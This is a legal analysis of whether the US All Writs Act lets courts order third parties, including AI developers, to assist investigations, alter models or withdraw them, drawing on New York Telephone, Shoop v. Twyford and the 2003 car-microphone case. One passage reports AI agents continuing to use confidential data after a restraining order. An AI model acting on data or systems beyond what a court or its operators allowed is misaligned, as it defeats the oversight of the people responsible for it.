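# The All Writs Act and AI developers: can a court order a company outside the case to assist, alter a model or switch it off?

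## What the All Writs Act allows a court to order

The All Writs Act is a 1789 United States statute that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other orders. For example, a judge who has signed a search warrant can use it to order someone else to help the police with the search. That person or company may be a third party, meaning one that is neither a party to the case nor accused of wrongdoing in it. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld such an order against a telephone company, and in 2016 the Justice Department tried to use the Act to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now hold conversations, accounts and software that investigators and litigants may want just as much. Whether a court could order a developer to help with one user, alter a model or switch it off depends first on what the Act lets a court order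 anyone to do.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1651. Writs* (2017) allows the Supreme Court and every court that Congress has created to "issue all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", so long as the writs are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". A writ is a formal written court order commanding someone to do something or to stop doing it, and jurisdiction is a court's legal authority over a matter. The provision does not mention companies, police or technology, and judges have used it for very different purposes. The Columbia Law Review's *All Writs Act* lists criminal investigations, the detention of military prisoners and the management of complex groups of lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption*, a 2016 survey for Congress, includes a case in which a court ordered a landlord to give access to security-camera tapes.

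### The three requirements

A writ under the Act must be in aid of the court's jurisdiction, necessary or appropriate, and agreeable to the usages and principles of law.

A writ is "in aid of" a court's jurisdiction when it helps the court exercise power it already has. The Act creates no jurisdiction of its own. Justice Souter (1999) explained this limit for the Supreme Court in *Clinton v. Goldsmith*. A court-martial had sentenced an Air Force major, James Goldsmith, to six years' confinement. After the conviction became final, the Air Force moved to drop him from its rolls under a new statute, and the military's highest appeals court used the Act to forbid it. The Supreme Court reversed because Congress had given the military court power to review the findings and sentences of courts-martial, and dropping an officer from the rolls is neither. Goldsmith argued that the injunction only protected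 his original sentence from an added punishment. Souter answered that nobody had changed the sentence; another agency had acted on its own authority. If someone had tried to change a sentence that an appeals court had affirmed, that court could have used the Act to enforce its judgment.

Litigants who overlook this limit tend to lose quickly. The D.C. Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a man's request for a trial court there to do what he thought a Texas trial court, its appeals court and the Supreme Court should have done.

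An order against a third party under the Act must support an underlying warrant, injunction or judgment. The government's 2016 application against Apple, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, relied on a 1979 appeals court decision about ordering technical help "in aid of a valid warrant". Without the warrant, the application would have had no basis. A judge who thinks a product is dangerous cannot use the Act to start a case about it.

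"Necessary or appropriate" is looser than it may sound. Until 1948 the statute said only "necessary", and even then the Supreme Court did not require that a court be physically unable to do its job without the writ. Under the usual formula, from the 1977 telephone case, a court may issue commands that "effectuate and prevent the frustration of orders" it has already made. But Souter described the power as essentially equitable, meaning that courts generally keep it for situations where ordinary legal remedies fall short. Goldsmith could have gone to a military records board and then to the regular federal courts, and that alone would have defeated his request.

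"Agreeable to the usages and principles of law" is the Act's vaguest phrase. Usages are the settled practices of courts, so a judge considers whether an order resembles what courts have traditionally done and fits with the rest of the law. For third parties, the Supreme Court added the New York Telephone factors in 1977: how close the third party is to the matter, how heavy the burden on it is, and how necessary its help is. Judges have also disagreed about whether a bill that Congress considered but never passed should count against an order. In *Decoding Pandora's Box*, Luo (2019) complains that such flexible language can justify either granting or refusing a request to unlock a device. That seems right as a description of the words alone, but the Supreme Court has made one limit much firmer than the text.

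### Filling gaps without overriding statutes

The 1789 version covered only writs that no statute had specifically provided for. Congress dropped that qualification when it reorganized the judicial code in 1948, but the U.S. Supreme Court concluded in *Pennsylvania Bureau of Correction v. United States Marshals Service* (1985) that the change did not give courts the power to issue writs where a statute already covers the matter.

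The case began in 1980, when Richard Garland, a prisoner, sued Philadelphia County officials, alleging that deputy sheriffs and guards had beaten him. Garland and four other prisoners were to testify. By then the state held Garland about 220 miles from Philadelphia and the others more than 100 miles away. A magistrate ordered the state wardens to bring the men to the county jail nearest the courthouse. He then ordered the U.S. Marshals Service, the federal agency that carries out court orders, to take them the rest of the way and guard them during the trial. The marshals objected. Pennsylvania's prison authority, which did not want to pay the whole cost, argued that courts should make "creative" use of their power because of the flood of prisoner lawsuits.

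Eight of the nine justices sided with the marshals. A federal statute already covered how to bring a prisoner to court. It required the writ to go to the custodian, the official who holds the prisoner, and the marshals were not the custodians. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the Act is a "residual source of authority", and that a statute controls where it "specifically addresses the particular issue at hand". Courts may not issue "ad hoc writs whenever compliance with statutory procedures appears inconvenient". Powell left open whether a judge might still call on the marshals in exceptional circumstances, such as serious security risks. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because he thought history gave courts far more authority over the marshals.

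Marshals exist largely to carry out the orders of federal courts, so they would have been easy to command if closeness to the court settled the matter. The result therefore shows how much weight an existing statute carries. In a footnote, Powell distinguished the 1977 telephone case on the same ground, because there the Act had filled a gap in the statutes by giving the court authority over the only company able to install the equipment. Powell did not say how closely a statute must match a problem before it "specifically addresses" it. A company resisting an order will want to find a statute close to the issue, and the applicant will want to show that the statute concerns something else.

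*Shoop v. Twyford* (2022) extended the limit to statutes that restrict what the court may ultimately do. Raymond Twyford, sentenced to death in Ohio for murder, filed a federal habeas corpus petition, which asks a federal court to rule a prisoner's imprisonment unlawful. He argued, among other things, that his trial lawyers should have presented evidence about a head injury from his teens. In 2019 he asked the district court to make the warden take him to a university hospital for a brain scan that the prison could not perform. The court agreed, citing the Act. According to Prelogar, Clarke and colleagues in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Neither Party*, it reasoned that the scan "could aid the Court", without identifying a claim that the results would support or deciding whether it could lawfully consider them. The appeals court found it enough that the scan "plausibly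 relates" to his claims.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. A 1996 statute on habeas cases largely limits the federal court to the evidence the state court had, and Twyford never explained how a new scan could be considered despite that limit. According to the official summary in Justia's *Shoop v. Twyford* (2022), a writ that lets a prisoner "fish for unusable evidence" is not necessary or appropriate in aid of the court's jurisdiction.

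The ruling is narrow. The majority did not decide whether the Act could ever support a trip for medical tests. The federal government's brief had argued that it could, but that Twyford had not shown enough to justify one. The four dissenters did not defend the order either. In the passages in Ballotpedia's *Shoop v. Twyford*, Justices Stephen Breyer and Neil Gorsuch object only to the Court's hearing the appeal at that stage. Still, Raman, writing on the legal news site SCOTUSblog, thought the decision might affect federal courts well beyond prisoner cases, and its reasoning does apply more widely. Someone who wants a third party's help should be able to explain beforehand what the court could lawfully do with the result.

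### From application to contempt

To get an order against a technology company, a federal prosecutor usually applies to a magistrate judge, who handles warrants and other preliminary matters for the district court. The magistrate judge often decides ex parte, meaning before hearing from the other side. Luo reports more than sixty applications since 2008 to make private companies, including Apple, Google and a large bank, bypass the locks on customers' devices or accounts. Judges issued many of the resulting orders under seal on the day of the request, with no objection from the company. The number of applications is therefore weak evidence of what the law permits, since in many of these matters nobody argued against the order.

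A magistrate judge can still refuse. In *Memorandum and Order* (2017), James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, held that the Act did not authorize an order the government had requested that same day. According to Midpage's *In re United States* (2017), agents had given a phone to a witness who consented in writing to the recording of every call. The software they had used for over a year went off the market, and the phone's service provider would not set up an interception without a court order, so the government asked for an order requiring 60 days of help. Yet the Congressional Research Service describes an earlier decision granting a very similar order, which required a provider to help with the consensual recording of a cell phone's communications. One magistrate judge's ruling does not bind another, so both decisions can stand.

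A company that receives an order can ask the magistrate judge to withdraw or narrow it, and can then ask a district judge to review it. The government has the same recourse after a refusal. Appealing to a higher court is less certain. Twyford's lawyers, Benza, Newman and colleagues, pointed out that the general appeals statute covers only "final decisions" of the district courts. SCOTUSblog explained before the *Shoop* ruling that orders in the middle of a case usually can't be appealed, apart from certain categories covered by the collateral-order doctrine. The *Shoop* majority let the warden's appeal go ahead in a footnote that Gorsuch called "terse". A company ordered to assist in someone else's continuing lawsuit might therefore have to establish its right to appeal before it could challenge the order in a higher court. Meanwhile it has to obey, unless a judge grants a stay, as the district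 court did for the warden.

A court can hold people who disobey its orders in contempt and fine or jail them. Techdirt, a technology news site, covered the case of Francis Rawls, whose electronic devices police had seized. On July 29, 2015, the government obtained a warrant to search the devices. Five days later it applied under the Act for an order making Rawls help carry out the warrant by unlocking them, and a judge eventually held him in contempt. Rawls was the suspect, so his case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a bystander. A company would probably face a fine that grows until it complies.

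### The parts of an AI service

An order to an AI developer would have to name something the developer can do. Most people use a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer holds user records such as account details and the text of requests and replies. It can hand over one person's records, or monitor or suspend one account, without changing the service for anyone else.

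Developers also build in safeguards, using training, filters and usage rules to make a model refuse or block some requests. A filter is typically a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs, so the developer can adjust it without changing the model. Training sets the model's behavior by adjusting the numbers inside it, and new training can change the answers that every user gets. Removing the influence of particular data is harder still. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described a business dispute in which a company called Capconvert argued that Signyl had trained models on its confidential information and kept using them after a court issued a temporary restraining order. Brown, on Signyl's side, admitted that AI agents had continued to use the information, but attributed this to leftovers from shutting the agents down. Signyl was a party to its case, so the court could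 issue orders to it without relying on the Act. A third party would have the same practical difficulty separating data from a system already running on it.

Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model if they have enough computing power. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot recall the copies. A developer may also lose control of a model that the public cannot download. In the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), from a dispute between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon, a federal court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its technology once it is running in a national security system. A court would achieve nothing by ordering a company to alter a copy that the company cannot reach.

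The broadest step is to withdraw the model for all users, and a narrower command can have the same result. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

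## The 1977 telephone case: United States v. New York Telephone

The Supreme Court's decision in this case is the main authority for making a company help under the Act. By five votes to four, the justices held that a federal judge could order the New York Telephone Company to help the FBI find out which numbers suspected gamblers were dialing on two telephones in Manhattan. Nobody accused the company of a crime, and the help would have cost it almost nothing. The majority justified its result mainly by pointing to the details of the case, so lawyers in later disputes keep returning to them.

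### The order and the company's refusal

On March 19, 1976, a federal district judge in New York authorized the FBI to attach devices called pen registers to two telephones at 220 East 14th Street. Justice Byron White described the facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). An FBI agent had sworn that people were running an illegal gambling business at the address, and the judge found probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. The FBI could record the numbers dialed for 20 days or until it had identified the gamblers' associates, whichever came first. The judge also directed New York Telephone to supply "all information, facilities and technical assistance" that the agents needed to work unnoticed, and told the FBI to pay for it at prevailing rates.

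A pen register records the numbers dialed on a telephone. On a rotary phone, each digit produces electrical pulses, which the device marked on a paper tape as dots or dashes, according to the appeals court's opinion in the same case, *Application of the United States of America* (Medina, 1976). A similar machine printed the digits dialed on touch-tone phones. The agents could not hear conversations this way or even tell whether anyone had answered. They wanted the numbers to see how far the business reached. At oral argument, the government's lawyer, Lawrence Wallace, explained that a bookmaker who has taken more bets of one kind than he can handle will call other bookmakers and ask them to take a share (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States v. New York Telephone Company*, 1977).

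The FBI had its own pen registers but needed a place to attach them without being noticed. Agents could run a cable from the gamblers' building, but these gamblers watched for surveillance and often changed addresses and phone numbers. The discreet method used a leased line, an unused telephone line that appears in the same terminal box as the suspect's line. Once someone connects the two lines, agents can attach the pen register to the leased line and monitor it from a distant location.

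The company told the FBI where the suspects' lines emerged and agreed to identify the right pairs of wires. It refused to lease the extra lines and suggested that the agents string cables from the apartment instead. The agents canvassed the neighborhood for four days but found no place to do this without alerting the gamblers, who would then have shut the operation down.

On March 30 the company asked the district judge to withdraw the part of the order that required its help, arguing that a judge could issue such an order only under Title III, the 1968 federal wiretap statute. The judge disagreed, the appeals court declined to suspend the order in the meantime, and on April 9 the company supplied the lines. The surveillance was over before any higher court ruled on it, but White considered the dispute anyway because pen register orders expire quickly and the company was sure to receive more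 of them.

The company's lawyer, George Ashley, told the justices that he objected to the precedent "for us and for citizens in general" and to helping with invasions of customers' privacy that no statute clearly allowed. He said he had no complaint about the pay.

### The appeals court's objection

New York Telephone had won 2–1 in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Judge Harold Medina accepted that the district judge could authorize the pen registers, and assumed for the sake of argument that the judge had some power to make the company help. But he held that using that power without a specific statute authorizing it was an abuse of discretion.

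Medina conceded that the order would be "worthless" without the company's help and that leasing a line was simple and routine. He still thought it "better not to take the first step", because upholding the order might give federal courts a general authority to "impress unwilling aid on private third parties", and nobody could be certain that judges would always protect those parties from overzealous officials. Congress could limit compelled help to certain crimes and certain kinds of assistance, but a court working only from the general words of the Act could not easily draw such lines.

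Judge Walter Mansfield, who dissented on this point, thought that judges, who already had the power to grant injunctions, would use this power sensibly too. He would have kept it for "cases of clear necessity" and accepted that a judge might have to refuse where the need was smaller or the burden greater. He also saw no reason to believe that the government would ever need, let alone demand, other kinds of help in investigating other crimes. The later applications to unlock customers' devices proved him wrong about that and showed that Medina was right about where the first step would lead. Still, Mansfield's method of weighing the need against the burden is close to what judges now do.

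### The warrant and the reach of the Act

White read Medina's ruling as a general ban on ordering anyone to help with a pen register. To reverse it, he only had to show that one such order was lawful.

White first considered whether the order authorizing the pen register was valid, because the company's duty depended on it. All nine justices agreed that the FBI did not need a wiretap order, since Title III regulates the interception of what people say and a pen register picks up none of that. White then held that courts could authorize the device under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. The rule mentions documents, books, papers and "any other tangible objects", but White treated these as examples and read the rule as flexible enough to cover electrical impulses. Six justices accepted that reading.

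Having found the warrant valid, White turned to the Act. Courts had already used it, without specific permission from Congress, to bring a prisoner to court to argue his own appeal and to let another prisoner obtain evidence for a habeas case. They had also used it to delay a merger until the Federal Trade Commission could review it. Quoting an earlier decision, White wrote that federal courts may use such writs "unless appropriately confined by Congress". In his view, courts kept this power when Congress had not addressed the matter, whereas Medina had wanted Congress to authorize its use first.

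He wrote that the Act extends to people outside the case who are "in a position to frustrate the implementation of a court order", even if they have done nothing wrong and taken no active step to get in the way. The Act can therefore cover a company that declines to act.

The precedents White cited for this are weaker than his confident wording suggests. Mansfield had described two of them. In one, a court required parents to send their son to a particular school under a desegregation plan, which they would have directly undercut by sending him elsewhere. In the other, a court made members of a bail committee answer questions about defendants who had fled, as courts have always required witnesses to do. Neither case involved technical work for the police. Mansfield acknowledged that apparently nobody had used the Act to support a search warrant until another appeals court did so shortly before.

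White accepted one general limit on court orders to third parties: "unreasonable burdens may not be imposed." He then explained why the order to the telephone company was acceptable, and later lawyers derived the three New York Telephone factors from his explanation.

### Closeness, burden and necessity

White concluded that the company was not "so far removed from the underlying controversy" that a court could not compel its help. The district judge had found probable cause to believe that the gamblers were using the company's lines for a criminal enterprise "on a continuing basis". The company knew this, and by refusing the "meager assistance" that the FBI needed, it threatened to obstruct an investigation into whether its customers were using its facilities lawfully. Wallace had made much the same point at the argument, saying that the company was not "an innocent bystander" because it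 was operating the lines for profit.

*Apple, the FBI, and the All Writs Act* (2016), a law professor's post on the blog Dorf on Law, gives an example of a company too remote from a case to be ordered to help. If the San Bernardino killer had owned an Android phone, the FBI presumably could not have made Apple help open it. Apple would have had the technical skill but no connection to the phone.

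White also wrote that the company was "a highly regulated public utility with a duty to serve the ...", so it could hardly claim a substantial interest in refusing. He added that it had no objection to pen registers as such, because it used them without court orders to check bills, detect fraud and prevent violations of law. In the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, Ashley tells the justices that the company used the devices only occasionally, for its own business, and that Congress had long treated this differently from police use. He accepts that a utility with a monopoly may owe more than an ordinary citizen, but says that statutes should spell out the extra duty. White relied on the company's status without addressing that argument.

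The burden was easy to assess because the FBI would pay the usual rates and the work took minimal effort and would not disrupt the company's operations. Mansfield had described the task as handing over some plans and flicking a switch at a central terminal. White considered only money, effort and disruption. He did not say whether a loss of customers' trust would count as a burden, how heavy a burden must be to become unreasonable, or whether full payment could make up for a very heavy one.

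On necessity, White wrote that without the company's help there was "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance successfully. The four-day search had shown that the agents could not do it alone, and they needed the leased line to learn who the gamblers' associates were. White was describing the facts of the case with that phrase, and earlier in the opinion he had repeated that a writ can be proper even when a court could physically manage without it. The government can therefore argue that it doesn't have to show impossibility, while a company can reply that the Court has approved compelled technical help only where the police had no alternative.

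White also thought the order was consistent with what Congress had done. A Senate report on the 1968 wiretap law had stated that the use of a pen register "would be permissible", and in 1970 Congress had required judges, on request, to order telephone companies to help with wiretaps. White thought it would be remarkable if Congress had meant to deny courts the power to order the same help with pen registers, which invade privacy much less.

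Medina had drawn the opposite conclusion from the 1970 amendment. Congress passed it soon after an appeals court in the West refused to order a telephone company to help without a statute authorizing it, which suggested to Medina that Congress also doubted whether courts had the power. White thought Congress was rejecting that court's decision. The sparse legislative record does not settle the matter. White also argued that wiretaps had a comprehensive statute and pen registers did not, so even if courts needed Congress's permission to order help with wiretaps, they might not need it for pen registers. Luo notes that Congress later regulated pen registers by statute too. That closed the gap in the 1977 case, but courts could still apply the reasoning to other technologies.

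### The facts a later court can distinguish

A company can argue that the decision doesn't apply to it because it is not a regulated monopoly with a duty to serve the public. A manufacturer can add that it sold the device long ago and no longer runs anything the suspect is using. The developer of a hosted AI model would find that second argument harder to make, because people who misuse the model do so on servers the developer controls.

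The company can also compare the work it is ordered to do with the work in the 1977 case. New York Telephone leased out existing lines for a device it already used itself. An order to create something new, or to do something the company avoids in its own business, would require much more. The FBI's agents also did most of the work themselves. One justice pointed out to Wallace that police who search a hotel room do not order the proprietor to help them search, although the proprietor can furnish a key. Wallace agreed that a key was the kind of help he had in mind. The leased line was similar, since it gave the agents access and they carried out the surveillance.

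None of these differences automatically defeats an order. White did not say that a third party must be a utility or must already use the technique the police want. He mentioned those facts because they made the case easy, and a judge in a harder case has to decide how much the result depended on them.

### Stevens's dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, thought that the district judge had no power to authorize the pen registers or to compel the company's help. Justice Potter Stewart thought the judge could authorize the pen registers but agreed with Stevens that the judge could not compel the company's help, which made the vote on that question five to four.

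Stevens argued that even if the warrant was valid, the majority had ignored two limits in the Act. A writ must help the court do its own work, and it must resemble a historic writ of the common law, the body of law that English and American judges built through their decisions.

Stevens agreed that a court has to be able to enforce its judgments, since it could not function if the parties were free to ignore them. But he argued that failed surveillance would have hurt only the government. He wrote that the court's jurisdiction "does not ride on the Government's shoulders" and would have been just as secure if the FBI had learned nothing. He thought the majority had treated the government's interest in a successful investigation as if it were the court's interest in its own authority.

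Justice Stevens did find a common-law precedent for ordering people to help the government, the writs of assistance used by British officials in the American colonies, but he thought it counted against the order. Officials had used these writs to search, on mere suspicion, people and property that the writs did not describe. The writs commanded "all officers and subjects of the Crown to assist in their execution" and remained in force until the monarch died. Stevens wrote that the Revolution was specifically intended to end their use. He understood why the majority did not cite them, but he could not see how an order with no better precedent was "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

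The comparison is a stretch as a description of what happened to New York Telephone. The 1976 order named two telephones, lasted 20 days, rested on probable cause and required help from one company. Stevens himself called it "not particularly offensive" and guessed that the company welcomed its defeat, since it would make a normal profit from future orders of this kind. Like Medina, he was concerned about the powers that later courts might find "lurking in the arcane language" of the Act.

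White replied in a footnote that the distinction between helping a court and helping a party was "specious". He wrote that courts normally use their jurisdiction to protect somebody's legal rights, and that an order bringing a prisoner to court for his own appeal helps both the prisoner and the court. In his view, the telephone company's assistance likewise prevented the "nullification of the court's warrant". Stevens answered that orders that aid a court's jurisdiction will usually benefit a party, but that many orders would benefit a party without aiding the court.

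Stevens is right about the logic, and White never explained where the boundary lies. But White has the better argument on these facts. A search warrant is a court's decision that a search may go ahead, and a company that can withhold a routine service needed for the search has a good deal of control over whether that decision takes effect.

White said less about a common-law model. He quoted Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, who wrote in 1928 that the authorities could still call on citizens to enforce justice "as in the days of Edward I". Ashley had told the justices that such cases concerned emergencies, like a felon escaping, not help that the police had planned in advance. White did not answer this directly, and he ended the footnote by saying that the Court was not deciding how far the law could enforce a citizen's general duty to help. So the decision does not establish that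 every person or company must assist the police when a judge asks.

### A test, or a description of one case?

White did not number his reasons or announce a test. In court against Apple in 2016, Justice Department lawyers wrote that the Supreme Court had "considered three factors" in 1977. Techdirt's *DOJ Keeps Pointing To A '3 Factor Test'* objected that no such test exists and that the government had omitted the telephone company's status as a regulated utility.

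The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom the article draws on, found the decision "frustratingly murky". He thought the rule against unreasonable burdens was comparatively clear, although it too lacked details. The rest of the key passage discusses the company's distance from the case, the need for its help, what it might find offensive, and cost, without explaining how these factors relate or how much weight each carries. For example, the company's own use of pen registers might show that it had no principled objection, that the order was a light burden, or both.

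Later readers have divided the passage in different ways. Luo counts five considerations, adding the nature of the company and the intent of Congress to the usual three of closeness, burden and necessity. In the 2017 phone-recording case on Midpage, Orenstein first required the government to satisfy the wording of the Act. He then listed the usual three as "additional factors" for deciding whether to use the power, while admitting that necessity repeats part of the statute. Luo finds a six-part version like this a little redundant, because the Supreme Court had used the three considerations to decide whether the order met the statute's wording. Apple (2016) also called the three "discretionary factors" in a brief opposing the government.

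The Eleventh Circuit's *USA v. Dontavious Blake* (2017) concerned an iPad that the FBI had seized but could not open. According to *All Writs Act could be used to get Apple to unlock iPad*, a summary of the decision, the court took five requirements from the 1977 case. The order must be necessary or appropriate to carry out an earlier order, must not be covered by another statute, and must not conflict with what Congress intended. The third party must not be too far removed from the case, and the burden on it must not be unreasonable. The court found that the order met all five, since Apple only had to connect the iPad to a computer and copy the data to a flash drive.

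Whether a court treats these considerations as "factors" or "requirements" can change the result. If closeness is a requirement, a company with no real connection to the case wins even when the task is easy and the police badly need it done, but a judge who treats closeness as only one factor could let the need outweigh it. A judge who treats the factors as discretionary can also refuse an order that satisfies the Act's text.

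The 1977 opinion reads more like a description of one case than a test, because White was rejecting a general ban and needed only one lawful example. Judges have since made it into a test because they had little else to rely on. The test is fairly clear when a company is closely connected to the crime, the work is trivial and the police have no alternative. White had no reason to address cases where the company is closely connected but the work is hard, or where its help would be useful but the police could manage without it.

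## The 2003 car microphone case: assistance that switches off a customer's service

In the 1976 gambling investigation, the suspects' telephones kept working while the FBI recorded the numbers they dialed. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide whether a judge can make a company assist investigators when doing so cuts off a customer's service. The FBI had been listening to suspects through an emergency system built into a car, and the system could not call for help properly while agents were using it. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the company should not have been ordered to assist. They relied on the federal wiretap statute, not the All Writs Act, so the decision does not directly limit orders under the Act. But the same court had ruled on two requests under the Act in 1979 and 1980, and the three decisions together give a fairly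 good idea of what a judge can make a business do.

### A stolen-car feature used as a bug

Judge Marsha Berzon described the system in the Ninth Circuit's *In the Matter of the Application of the United States* (2003), which lawyers usually call *The Company v. United States* because the court did not name the company. According to The Register's *Court limits in-car FBI spying* (2003), the investigation took place in Las Vegas in 2001, and court records strongly suggested that the company was ATX Technologies, which made the "Tele Aid" systems in Mercedes cars.

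The car had a cellular connection that could reach only two call centers. The driver had one button for emergencies, one for information and one for roadside assistance. The emergency button called the company, and the car also called it automatically if an airbag inflated. Calls from the other two buttons normally went to a different firm.

When a customer reported a theft, the company could signal the car to enter a recovery mode. If the engine was running and there was reception, the car then phoned the company, and the operator could hear everything said inside. The people in the car had no sign that anyone was listening. The company intended the recovery mode for catching thieves, but the FBI could also use it to listen through a microphone already in the car. An operator only had to open the connection and transfer the call to the agents.

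In recovery mode, however, the information and roadside buttons did nothing. If someone pressed the emergency button, or a crash set off the airbags, the system only sent a tone over the line that was already open. An agent might hear the tone, but agents would not always be listening, because the wiretap statute requires them to avoid conversations unrelated to the investigation.

A district judge issued a series of ex parte orders, each requiring the company's help for thirty days. The company complied with the first and refused the next, and the government asked the judge to hold it in contempt. After a hearing he declined, but he found that the work was not unreasonably burdensome and told the company to comply. It complied from then on but continued to object. The orders had expired before the appeals court ruled, but the court decided the case anyway, for the same reasons as the Supreme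 Court in 1977.

### What the wiretap statute requires

Congress amended Title III in 1970 to add a duty to help, which covers bugs as well as wiretaps. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2518(4) (*Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*), a surveillance order must, on request, direct a communications provider, "landlord, custodian or other person" to furnish "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary to accomplish the interception". They must do this unobtrusively and "with a minimum of interference with the services" they give the person under surveillance. The government pays their reasonable expenses.

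All three judges agreed that this duty covered the company. The company had argued that it was not a communications provider, because another firm ran the cellular network. Berzon answered that customers paid the company for their airtime and never dealt with that firm. She thought a drive-through restaurant with an intercom would be different, since the intercom is only incidental to selling food.

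She also found that the company was an "other person", which she read as someone who provides a service to the target and is "uniquely situated" to help with the interception. The company argued that the phrase covered only businesses whose property the suspects were using to commit the crime. Berzon disagreed, because people can discuss a crime in an apartment they aren't using to commit it. The statute therefore covers some companies that could argue, under the New York Telephone factors, that they were too remote from the crime.

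The company also could not object that its own staff would have to do the work. A 1986 Senate report had stated that landline telephone companies should not have to perform wiretaps themselves. Berzon explained that agents tapping a landline need only access to the wires, so they do not need the company's staff to carry out the wiretap. Agents could not listen inside the car without the company's help, however, and the statute covers whatever help is necessary.

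### How much interference is "a minimum"?

Berzon accepted that the statute allows some interference, without saying how much, but held that it does not allow surveillance that completely shuts down the service. She wrote that a carpenter asked to do a routine repair "with a minimum of expense" may not run up a million-dollar bill, even if there is no cheaper way to do it. The company had promised its customer that someone would respond in an emergency, and it could not keep that promise while the FBI was using the line.

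Judge Richard Tallman, dissenting, thought that "a minimum" meant the least possible. He concluded that the agents had met this condition because they had used the only method available, and wrote that "even the complete shutdown of a service can represent the minimum interference". He also doubted that there had been a shutdown, because nothing in the record showed that anyone in the car had tried to use the system during the surveillance. He thought the majority was only guessing that agents would have ignored an emergency tone. A company that suffered real hardship could, in his view, still plead undue burden. The company in this case had argued that people might not subscribe if they learned about the eavesdropping, but the district judge had found the evidence insufficient.

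Tallman read the condition as stopping agents from choosing a disruptive technique when they had a gentler one, but never as stopping the surveillance itself. The words can support either meaning, and Berzon admitted that Congress had not explained them. But she has the better argument about what the customer lost. People pay for an emergency line so that it will work if they crash, and disconnecting it takes away that protection even on a day when they don't need it.

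Tallman had a stronger argument about the 1977 telephone case. Berzon had cited Justice White's remark that the order there caused "no disruption to its operations". Tallman pointed out that White was discussing the telephone company's operations and had not considered the effect on its customers. So a customer's loss of service does not clearly count as a burden under the Act unless the company is harmed too, for instance by breaking its contracts.

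### Carrying the decision over to the Act

In a footnote, Berzon explained why she would not simply apply the rules of the telephone case. The Act is so general that the Supreme Court had to read a limit on burdens into it, whereas Title III is "an intricately worded statute" that sets its own limits, so "there is no gap to fill". A company resisting an order under the Act therefore cannot rely on Title III's phrase "a minimum of interference", and the government should not be able to use the Act to avoid that requirement when it wants to intercept conversations. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision about transporting prisoners leads to the same result, since a statute that specifically addresses an issue controls instead of the Act.

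The FBI wanted to hear conversations in the car, and the loss of the emergency service was a side effect. Someone who asks a court to switch off a harmful product wants the interruption itself, and the carpenter example doesn't help a court decide whether to grant that request. The more useful lesson is that a judge should consider what customers would lose as well as what the company would spend. Only one car lost its service, and a judge had found probable cause to believe that criminals were using the car to make plans, but two appeals judges still thought the loss was too great. An order that withdrew a model from all users would take a service away from people who aren't suspected of anything.

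In another footnote, Berzon thought the company might well be able to build a system that let agents listen without disabling the other features, but Title III did not require it to. She contrasted Title III with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 statute that makes telecommunications carriers build in the ability to assist wiretaps. Even CALEA exempts information services and does not let law enforcement agencies dictate a specific design, according to the text in Open Casebook's *The Encryption Debate* (2023). The district judge had classed the car company as a carrier, but the government did not defend that finding on appeal.

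The company therefore won because of how its product worked. If the car had been able to make a second call during the surveillance, the company would probably have lost. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Register that the ruling was not a victory for privacy, because it allows the same eavesdropping whenever the service can keep running.

A later dispute over encryption raised a similar problem. Pfefferkorn's *Court Refuses to Shed Light on Government's Attempt to Break Facebook Messenger Encryption* (2019) recounts that the Justice Department reportedly had a wiretap order for suspected MS-13 gang members and wanted Facebook to break the encryption on their Messenger voice calls. Fox News' *Facebook avoids U.S. government wiretap of encrypted Messenger phone calls* reported that a judge in Fresno, California, refused because he agreed with Facebook that the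 work would impose an undue burden contrary to the wiretap statute's assistance provision. That would extend the protection from a customer's service to burdens on the company itself, but other companies can hardly rely on a decision they cannot read. The *Order Denying Motion to Unseal* (2019) kept the records secret because the court thought separating the sensitive wiretap information from the rest was "simply impossible".

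### The trace that only the telephone company could run

The Ninth Circuit had already upheld an order for hands-on help under the Act in the Mountain Bell case. In 1978 a tax agent in Phoenix was receiving calls from a man who solicited bets on professional sports. Under a first court order, the agent traced the man to a sporting goods store. The agent then wanted to know who was calling the store, and a district judge ordered the telephone company, Mountain Bell, to trace the calls.

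The Ninth Circuit's *In the Matter of the Application of the United States of America* (1980) explains how the trace worked. Unlike a pen register, a trace lists the numbers from which other people call. Mountain Bell's switching equipment was fully automated, so a technician had to program its computers, twelve in this case, to detect calls to the store's three numbers. The computer briefly held each call while it found the tracing program and recorded the caller's number if it could, then put the call through. This took two and a half times as much machine time as a normal call.

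Mountain Bell argued that the 1977 decision covered only "meager assistance" to agents who did the surveillance themselves, while this order made the company carry out the whole search. Judge William Orrick called that "a distinction without a difference". The agents had chosen the numbers and would decide how to use the results, and only the company could do the technical work. Under his reasoning, a company cannot defeat an order merely by showing that its own employees would do all the work.

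Several details made the tracing easy to justify. Mountain Bell ran identical traces without a court order when customers received threats or obscene calls. Its witnesses said that the traces tied up a machine used for maintenance, but they could not point to a malfunction. Taking account of the company's objections to the earlier order, the district judge limited the trace to 20 days and to the hours between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., excluded manual tracing, did not require employees to stand by, and ordered the government to pay. He also required "a minimum of interference to the telephone service". The Act does not contain that condition, but a judge can write it into an order.

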